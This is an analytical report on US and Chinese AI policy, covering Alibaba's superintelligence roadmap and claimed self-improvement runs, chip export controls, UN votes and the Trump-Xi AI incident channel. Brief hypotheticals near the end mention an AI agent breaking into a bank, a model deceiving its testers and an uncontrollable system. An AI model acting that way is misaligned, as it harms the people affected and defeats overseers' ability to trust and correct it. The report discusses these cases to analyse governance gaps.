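Wu said almost nothing about risk. Near the end he asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He then described programmers who give an AI one instruction and get a finished system overnight, and compared ASI to electricity, which multiplied people's physical strength. He did not mention losing control of AI, its use as a weapon, or regulation. He came closest to a warning when he said that the usual way of accessing models over the internet does not adequately protect privacy.

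The omission matters most in the third stage. People still define the goals in the second stage, but in the third, AI systems would correct their own biases and redesign themselves, and Wu did not say who would check the corrections. People who fear superintelligence worry about this process. Keeping AI under human control had been Chinese diplomatic policy since 2023, so Wu could have mentioned it without political risk.

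Wu was giving a keynote to customers and developers, so Alibaba may well have safeguards that he didn't describe. But he evidently did not think he needed to defend the goal of building superintelligence.

### From Wuzhen to the 2026 conference

Wu was more cautious on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, an annual event that the Chinese government backs. According to the transcript in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), he kept the three stages but said that surpassing humans "remains far in the future". He opened with the State Council's AI Plus policy and said he was confident that China could meet its 2035 goal. He spent much of the speech on helping old people, children and people with disabilities benefit from AI, and finished by promising an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive intelligent future".

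Wu's Hangzhou speech had said the path to ASI was becoming clearer, but he had never given a date for ASI, so the Wuzhen speech doesn't contradict it. The change of emphasis suited the Wuzhen audience, which included more officials.

In March 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse in Beijing that the ultimate purpose of AI was widespread use for the benefit of society and that training the strongest model was the wrong contest, as 陳 reports in *繞開晶片弱項！蔡崇信曝中國AI優勢靠三張底牌*. He thought that whoever put AI to best use would win. This was a strange message six months after his chief executive announced a roadmap to ASI, but both messages suit a company that sells cloud services, because widespread use and enormous models both require a lot of computing power.

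At the Apsara Conference in September 2026, Wu talked mostly about "machine intelligence". He estimated that machines do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as humans, and predicted that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much as humans and handle 99.9 per cent of cognitive work, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). 联合早报's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) reports that he also said machine intelligence was not a substitute for human intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.9 per cent figure.

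ASI had become less prominent but was still Alibaba's goal. The company plans models with between 5 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, the variables a model learns in training, compared with 2.4 trillion in its flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max. Wu said the aim was to complete longer and more complex tasks and advance toward ASI, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*.

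### Has Alibaba started on the third stage?

Alibaba also claimed progress on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make a better version of itself. This is close to Wu's second condition for ASI. According to the company's press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), Qwen 3.8 Max completed 33 cycles of improvement over a month of automated runs.

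*吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 锌产业, describes how the model looked through test logs and user feedback to find its own weaknesses, set up a process for generating training data, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. Alibaba tried the new data on a small model, then used whatever worked to train the large one. The large model's score on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rose from 40 to 45.

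Accounts differ on how much of this happened without people. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) describes "zero participation" by humans, while *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports "limited human involvement". Alibaba credits the higher score to self-improvement combined with other training techniques, so outsiders cannot tell how much the automated runs contributed.

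Even on Alibaba's account, this is a small part of what Wu described in 2025. The model improved the data for its own training but did not redesign its own architecture, and user logs are very different from raw data about the physical world. Alibaba says that in a separate experiment, the model spent more than 60 hours redesigning a chip component and reduced its area by 42 per cent. These useful engineering results are also evidence that Alibaba is researching its stated route to ASI and isn't only using the term to impress investors.

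### How much Alibaba has spent

By the end of June 2026, Alibaba had invested RMB 190 billion of the promised 380 billion, which Wu said was on schedule (金融界's *阿里集团CEO吴泳铭：到6月季度末 AI基建投入资金已达1900亿 CapEx预计三年之内回本* (2026)). The company had said in May that it would exceed the plan but gave no new total, according to The Standard's *Alibaba to exceed planned AI spending and says margin is secondary*. In August it raised about $10 billion by selling new shares to pay for computing infrastructure and data centres.

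In September, Wu set a new target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Goldman Sachs estimated that Alibaba had about 5 or 6 gigawatts at the time and would have to spend RMB 200 billion to 300 billion a year to reach the target, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026). The target is twice the 10 gigawatts that Stargate's partners promised, though it covers all of Alibaba's data centres and has a later deadline.

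The spending has strained Alibaba's finances. In the quarter to September 2026, capital expenditure rose 60 per cent to RMB 50.5 billion and the company spent RMB 34.5 billion more cash than it took in, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Its AI laboratories and apps also lost RMB 10.5 billion, partly because the Qwen app is expensive to run.

On 19 November, Wu told analysts that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing power and its overall investment plan. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that he said governments were changing their policies on computing power and that new export controls would affect the next year's products and services. The United States had introduced limits on remote access to chips three days earlier. Wu still expected spending to peak between 2027 and mid-2028, as more of Alibaba's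 own chips became available.

Most of this spending would make sense even if Alibaba did not believe in superintelligence. Revenue from its AI cloud and computing services grew 53 per cent in the same quarter, and Wu wants the cloud business to earn more than $100 billion a year from outside customers by 2030. Alibaba uses the data centres both to train Qwen and to serve those customers, so, as with Stargate, their size is weak evidence of how much effort is going into ASI.

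### Was the speech unusual in China?

Afra Wang, who writes about technology in China and Silicon Valley, was surprised by the 2025 speech. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), she calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. She had previously found a "faith gap" in China, where people constantly used the term AGI but did not believe in it. Chinese founders preferred to talk about applications, and China had no well-known equivalent of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

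Wang's explanation is partly political. In 2020 Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and the authorities then stopped Alibaba's sister company Ant from listing on the stock market. A campaign against large internet companies followed, and executives learned to talk about compliance instead of grand visions. Wang thinks confidence returned after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released models in late 2024 that performed about as well as leading American ones while using much less computing power.

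DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Zhipu, another model developer, hosted a summit called AGI-Next with Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. The speakers included Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, the chief executive of Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin, and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese laboratories thus commonly announce AGI as a goal, though the largest companies have varied. KrASIA describes Tencent as concentrating first on using AI in its existing businesses.

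The conversation at the summit was much more sober than Wu's speech, and the researchers worried about whether China could lead at all. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has a translation. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen until he left the company two months later, said that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's. Yao Shunyu of Tencent wondered whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. He also said that Chinese researchers preferred safe problems and could usually reproduce an idea within months once someone else had proved it.

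Wu's speech was unusual mainly because he runs a company with tens of billions of dollars to spend and said "superintelligence" where others said "AGI". He also said it in public, after years in which Chinese executives had avoided such talk. KrASIA points out that the roadmap was not very original, since Google DeepMind had already published a scale of AGI levels that ends in "superhuman".

### How the Chinese state treated Alibaba

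Officials and state media have been friendly to Alibaba, mostly because of its open models and their practical uses. Even before the speech, China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) promoted Qwen as a way to spread AI to more sectors. In 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV interviewed Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer about why Chinese models were becoming a foundation for AI worldwide. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* (2026) has a translation.

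In July 2026 Sheng Lei, deputy director of the State Information Center, a government research body, gave the opening speech at an Alibaba Cloud forum in Shanghai. According to 赵, in *阿里云WAIC论坛*, he talked about AI agents coming into widespread use and proposed tokens, the small units of text that models process, as a measure of AI's real productivity. Neither point depends on the idea of superintelligence.

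All this makes it unlikely that Beijing seriously rebuked Wu, though it doesn't amount to an endorsement of his goal. The authorities had shown in 2020 and 2021 that they would punish companies whose leaders embarrassed them, and Wang notes that even a Tang dynasty poem posted by the head of the delivery company Meituan drew official scrutiny. Yet Wu repeated the ASI goal a year after announcing it, at a conference that Alibaba organises with Hangzhou's local government. He would probably not have done so if Beijing had told him to stop.

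Official silence about the goal itself would be harder to interpret, because officials might approve of the goal, regard it as marketing, or prefer not to alarm Washington by praising it. Silence would be better evidence that Beijing doesn't think trying to build superintelligence is wrong than that it shares the ambition. A government that thought the attempt was wrong would have a strong reason to object when one of its largest companies announced one, and China's government has more power over its companies than most.

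### Does Beijing itself want AGI?

The strongest evidence that the Chinese government has other priorities is "AI Plus", the policy that Wu praised in Wuzhen. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its main guidelines in August 2025, a month before the Hangzhou speech. They call for using AI in science, industry, consumer services, welfare, government and international cooperation. The adoption targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council also wants China to enter a new stage of "intelligent" economic and social development by 2035.

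Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted that "the document doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes". He found that it contains little about the most advanced systems and focuses on how AI at roughly today's level can serve the Communist Party's economic, social and political goals. Wang quotes his analysis alongside her account of Wu's speech.

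Other official texts also emphasize applications. In April 2025, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that China's AI development should be oriented towards applications. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for full implementation of AI Plus and for China to take a leading position in the industrial use of AI. If the government expected superintelligence within a few years, it would probably plan for more than high adoption rates.

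There is some evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation would mean that China's leaders endorsed AGI by name, and the second that they were talking about models like ChatGPT, released five months earlier. In the same sentence, the Politburo asked officials to guard against risks. A single ambiguous phrase is weak evidence, particularly when later documents put much more weight on applications.

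Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". Wu's speech seemed to support his claim. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contributed to an NBC News article about the speech. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), the article challenges the common view that China cares only about practical applications while the United States pursues frontier research. That challenge is fair for Chinese companies, but a company's roadmap doesn't show what the State Council wants, just as Altman's ambitions don't show what the White House wants.

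The better argument for worrying about AI Plus comes from Wu's theory. He thinks AI needs raw data from the physical world to surpass humans, and that it will get this data as people use agents in factories, logistics and research. If he is right, a government that spreads AI through every industry is creating one of his two conditions for ASI, whatever its reasons. Beijing could also take control of a private project later if the project began to look decisive. But under AI Plus, China would be moving towards superintelligence without aiming for it, and Wu's theory is untested and his company sells cloud computing.

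Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, but concentrated spending would be better evidence of a Chinese state bid for superintelligence than any speech. The case would become much stronger if the central government started paying for one laboratory's training runs, or ordered other companies to give up their chips so that the laboratory could continue. So far, Alibaba's finances are evidence against such a bid, since the company has been selling shares and running down its cash to pay for data centres.

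## Do the two governments act as differently as they talk?

The two governments act differently, but less differently than they talk. Washington restricts who can use advanced chips and opposes United Nations work on AI, while Beijing supports the UN work and complains about the chip restrictions. Both encourage their companies to build more capable AI, and each has used export controls to pressure the other.

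### Six questions for both plans

| Question | White House plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | Part of "a new frontier of scientific discovery" | "a new frontier in human development" |
| Who benefits? | Americans first, through "a worker-first AI agenda" | All countries, "especially the Global South" |
| What is the danger? | Adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment" | "misuse and abuse of AI technologies" |
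| Who should decide? | "like-minded nations working together" | All countries, with "the U.N. as the main channel" |
| What should others do? | "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| What limits apply? | Few, since companies should be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" | Undefined ones, since countries should "explore categorized and tiered management approaches" |

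The plans differ most in their requests to other countries. The White House wants other countries to copy American export controls, while the Chinese drafters want such barriers removed. Both positions are part of the same dispute over chips, and neither government uses its plan to ask other countries to stop building more powerful AI.

Short quotations leave out that American officials also warned about AI-assisted weapons, as an earlier section described, and that the Chinese drafters mentioned "unprecedented risks". But the two texts differ in tone throughout. American officials refer to adversaries about 15 times in their plan's three pillars. The Chinese drafters never mention an adversary and use the word "cooperation" ten times.

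The documents also have different purposes. The American plan is a list of jobs for federal agencies. A declaration to foreign guests, like the Chinese plan, would sound more cooperative even if the same government had written both. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, is consistent with this description of the American plan. It classes the plan as applying mainly to government and lists 14 governance strategies but only one incentive for compliance. These tags are provisional because a second editor had not yet checked them.

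### Three readings of the contrast

The simplest reading is that both governments mean what they say, and other countries face a real choice between rivalry and cooperation. Beijing has said much the same thing since 2023 and has written it into a treaty, which it has ratified. Washington has told the Security Council that it rejects global governance of AI. Their offers to other countries also differ. An American partner gets the best hardware, with conditions on what it may sell to whom, while a WAICO member gets training and a seat in the organization, with hardly any obligations. That difference matters to a poor country even if Beijing's motives are selfish.

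A more sceptical reading is that the two governments are pursuing different strategies in one contest. Each wants other countries to adopt its technology and standards. The United States has the best chips, so it sells complete AI packages to friendly countries and keeps the chips from rivals. China is short of chips but has strong open models and plenty of engineers, so it offers models and courses. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, written for Chinese officials, aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and cooperation could be how China intends to get there.

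The last reading is that each government's language depends on its audience and position. The leading country benefits from being left alone, while the country behind gains from rules that spread technology, slow the leader or give every state one vote. If China had the best chips and America were trying to buy them, American diplomats might be the ones talking about a shared good for humanity.

These readings lead to different expectations. If Beijing's talk of cooperation is sincere, Beijing should sometimes accept limits that hurt its own interests. If the two governments are running rival strategies, each should use coercion wherever it has the means, whatever its diplomats say. If a government's position explains its language, the language should change when the position does, and a new president shouldn't make much difference.

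### Rules for developers at home

China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the United States regulates its own. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures also set rules for content, including the "core socialist values" requirement mentioned earlier. But they exempt research and development that does not reach the public in China. A laboratory could train a far more capable model than any on the market without breaching the measures, as long as it did not release a product.

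In Washington, by contrast, the 2025 plan sought to limit regulation of AI. It told agencies to review every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden to ensure none advanced theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the communications regulator to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But the plan said regulators should, "over time", explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Some states went further on their own. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

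Both governments also care about the political content of what AI models write. Beijing enforces its preferences by law on any AI service offered to the public. Washington contracts only with developers whose models it considers free of ideological bias, and it wants the standards agency NIST to revise its guide to AI risks to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The Chinese approach is much more coercive, since a company can decline a US federal contract and stay in business.

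China's rules are some evidence that Beijing cares about more than catching up with the US in AI, since otherwise it would free its companies from regulation, as the Trump administration tried to do while the US was ahead. But the rules are poor evidence that Beijing would limit how capable AI becomes, because the Communist Party would want to control what chatbots tell the public even if it were not competing with the US, as it already controls newspapers and social media.

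### Computing power, open models and copying

Spending doesn't help much to tell the readings apart, because a government would need data centres whether it sincerely wanted to share AI or to dominate it. Stargate and Alibaba's building programme are both as large as their owners can finance, and companies pay for most of the building in both countries. According to the Shanghai government's English-language website, the cooperation plan that Chinese departments issued in July 2026 includes improving access to computing power. This detail favours China's account of itself, since China has little computing power to spare.

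Both governments favour open models, but they give different reasons. The White House hopes American open models will become global standards and thinks they help start-ups and researchers, but it leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. It also proposed a financial market in computing power, like those for other commodities, so that start-ups and others without their own data centres would not have to sign long contracts with cloud companies. The Chinese government wants cross-border open-source communities and "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" allows large exceptions, because each government would decide for itself what is sensitive.

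Releasing open models also helps whoever is behind. Customers who would not pay for the second-best model may well use it if it is free, which takes revenue from the leader. Chinese open releases are therefore consistent with both national generosity and a company's attempt to catch up. A better test would be whether a Chinese laboratory with a clear lead kept giving its best models away.

Copying is a more contentious subject. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, repeated the accusation on Fox News. Outsiders could not check the evidence. The AI Action Plan later directed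 defence and intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. The accusation may well be true, but it doesn't tell us much about the two governments' intentions, because the leading company will nearly always be the one complaining about copying.

### Export controls up to November 2026

American conduct matches American language most closely on export controls. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to less powerful chips and to more countries through which chips might reach China. After that change, 43 countries were subject to a licence requirement, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

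Biden's officials went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, sorted countries into three tiers and restricted exports of advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the administration also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, risked breaking American export law. Trump's team wanted to sell more chips to friendly countries and discourage them from buying Chinese ones.

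That left a gap, because Chinese companies that could not import chips could still rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of both Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

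The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million "total processing performance" (TPP) to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000.

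The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is less than a thousandth of the computing power Epoch AI attributes to Stargate's Abilene site. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips with a similar rating, so the threshold is low enough to cover serious training runs by Chinese companies.

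BIS anticipated some of the ways around the rule. A Chinese customer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its order among linked data centres, because their capacity counts together. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such a customer above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days to get one. Suppliers have to ask who the centre's customers are. The law firm Katten warns in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that if the operator won't say, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

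Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to almost anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. The rule's manufacturing provisions also affect companies in friendly countries. Chip designers in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

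Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule is not a complete ban, since BIS will consider licence applications case by case. The rule also formally abolished Biden's Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. An administration trying to keep the most capable AI inside America's borders would have had a reason to keep that control. Trump's officials restrict chip exports but let American companies decide how to sell what they make with the chips.

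Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five newly restricted countries, had signed the WAICO agreement in July. Several other founding members, including Russia, Belarus, Cambodia, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Nicaragua, are under American arms embargoes. Suppliers need American licences to send advanced chips to at least 11 of WAICO's 38 founders, including China. WAICO membership is unlikely to be the reason for the new restrictions, because they also cover Singapore and Thailand, which are not members. But the restrictions now give many WAICO members a practical reason to share China's opposition to technology barriers.

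### How Beijing responded

China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of one country's law to govern conduct in others (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries said the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed.

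The rule took effect at an awkward time, on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* adds that the 2025 trade truce was due to expire in January, and that Jensen Huang, the American industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

Beijing has a point about long-arm jurisdiction, since a Malaysian company renting out computers in Malaysia has to investigate its customers for the American government. But Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to have the computing power, as it did when it complained about chip controls earlier.

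China has also tried to control exports from other countries. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Rare earths are metals needed for chipmaking equipment, motors and weapons, and China dominates the supply. The ministry said it would review applications case by case for goods to be used in advanced chips, or in AI with military potential.

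Beijing could fairly say that Washington started it. Ten days earlier, the United States had introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own by half or more. After trade talks that autumn, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. The American suspension ends on 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A government can be cooperative and still retaliate when pressured, but the Chinese measure would have applied to companies all over the world that had no part in the dispute. China could impose it because it leads this one industry.

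### Votes on AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly used to agree about AI. The United States drafted its first resolution on the subject, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024, as China News Service's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* reports. China followed in July 2024 with a resolution urging help for developing countries, which 140 countries backed, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The Biden administration supported it.

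That agreement ended after the change of president. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia. Washington's opposition extends even to a panel that can write reports but can't tell any country or company what to do.

At the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative again rejected global governance of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said this position served some major powers' efforts to keep their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Trump had told the UN that America was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, which lent some support to Fu's description.

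The November vote is harder to interpret. Russia introduced a draft in the Second Committee, the Assembly's economic committee, on supporting the scientific panel and the UN's global dialogue on AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. The Russian reports give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, but it gives the same number for a trade resolution the committee also voted on, so one figure may be a mistake.

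China, India and Brazil voted for the draft, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies, but the 57 opponents did not all share the American view. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia, one of WAICO's founders, abstained because the text did not secure money to help poor countries take part in the dialogue. The plenary vote was due in December.

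Talks on autonomous weapons divide countries differently. In Geneva on 21 November, 128 states agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed making it legally binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's opposition came three days before the committee approved its resolution on sharing civilian AI. Russia is well behind in civilian AI and has spent years fighting a war with drones.

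### Which evidence tells the readings apart

Much of this conduct would look the same under any of the three readings. Both countries would build data centres, American companies would accuse Chinese ones of copying, and China would protest against chip controls, whether or not Chinese diplomats believed in cooperation. Open models don't show which reading is right either.

The American record at the UN suggests that being ahead or behind in AI doesn't explain everything about how a government acts. The United States was ahead in March 2024, when it wrote a cooperative resolution that the whole General Assembly supported. It was still ahead in February 2026, when it voted almost alone against a panel of scientists, but the president had changed. Audience doesn't explain the American record well either, since US officials have said much the same thing about global governance to foreign diplomats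 as to voters at home.

The US administration probably voted against the panel in February because it dislikes international bodies having any authority over AI, as its officials say. A government that only wanted influence would have done better to support the panel and get sympathetic experts onto it. Voting no gained Washington very little and separated it from its allies.

For China, the evidence points more towards strategy and position. Its rare-earth controls are the best test, because China has something to withhold in that industry, and it used the same kind of controls that it condemns when Washington uses them. The Russian votes fit the same pattern of a government asking for rules where it is weak and resisting them where it is strong. Beijing's support for the UN is real and consistent, but no vote described here required China to slow down a laboratory, open one to inspectors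 or give up an export it cared about.

China's 2025 plan did not ask for a ceiling on how capable AI may become. That rule would do the most for the country in second place, because it would stop the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Its absence counts against the view that China talks about rules simply because it is behind. Chinese officials may have thought that Washington would never agree or that a ceiling would be impossible to check, or they may have wanted to leave Chinese companies free to exceed any such limit.

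## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on, and why do they name it differently?

By the end of November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times in a year. Their governments had agreed to hold talks about AI, to open a channel for serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. These safeguards do not oblige either country to slow down. Even when the two governments published the same agreement, they named it differently, because Washington now calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and Beijing still calls it AI.

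### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk

Trump's visit to China in May was the first by an American president since 2017. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said that China and the United States, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on both developing and governing the technology. Xinhua's report has no date or agenda for the talks.

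The American account has a different emphasis. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) credits Trump with "delivering" for American workers, farmers and industry, and opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

US and Chinese officials had already held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but the talks did not become a regular event. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists run by DigiChina at Stanford University, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the consultation channels that came out of Trump's May visit. That caution was reasonable, since a government gives up very little by agreeing to talk.

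### Washington in September: a dialogue and an incident channel

The second summit produced more than the first. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that count as threats to national security.

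The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. A little over four hours later, Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a list of eight outcomes, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI.

| Point | White House | Xinhua (translated) |
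|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI" incidents | For AI incidents |
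| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two versions agree closely apart from the name, but the White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while Beijing described it as still to be set up. AI came seventh on the Chinese list, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

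The White House also adopted the word "respect" from the Chinese side. In May it described the relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three terms as in the Chinese list. Washington was therefore willing to share vocabulary when it gave up little by doing so, but Beijing did not adopt Washington's term "super intelligence".

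The channel's main weakness is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An American AI agent that broke into a Chinese bank would be an easy case. It is much harder to say whether a company should report a model that deceived its testers but never left the laboratory. Either government would want to know about such a model in the other's country, but the company would want to keep it secret. The American proposal, which covers incidents that threaten national security, would probably leave it out.

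Neither side promised to disclose progress towards superintelligence either. The channel is for telling the other country that something has gone wrong, which may be too late if the problem is a system nobody can control.

### Did the November talks happen, and does the channel work?

The Korea Times took the "next exchange" in the American text to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent encouraged that reading on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported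 the remarks as the launch of the dialogue, though the White House had declared it established six weeks earlier.

The exchange may have been the presidents' meeting on 19 November. Trump and Xi met for about an hour, according to The Straits Times, and also had Iran, farm exports and Taiwan to discuss. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The meeting would have been too short to compare methods for testing models, which is a job for engineers.

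Officials may have met separately, but no public announcement of a meeting had surfaced by late November. On trade, by contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agricultural group would meet soon. The presidents talked about AI in November, as both governments had promised, but the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected is unconfirmed.

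There is even less evidence that the incident channel works. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government is known to have said since then that the channel is open or which office would answer. Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The June 1963 agreement that created that link specified the cable route and the equipment, and the link was running about ten weeks later. The AI channel had no published rules nine weeks after the Washington summit.

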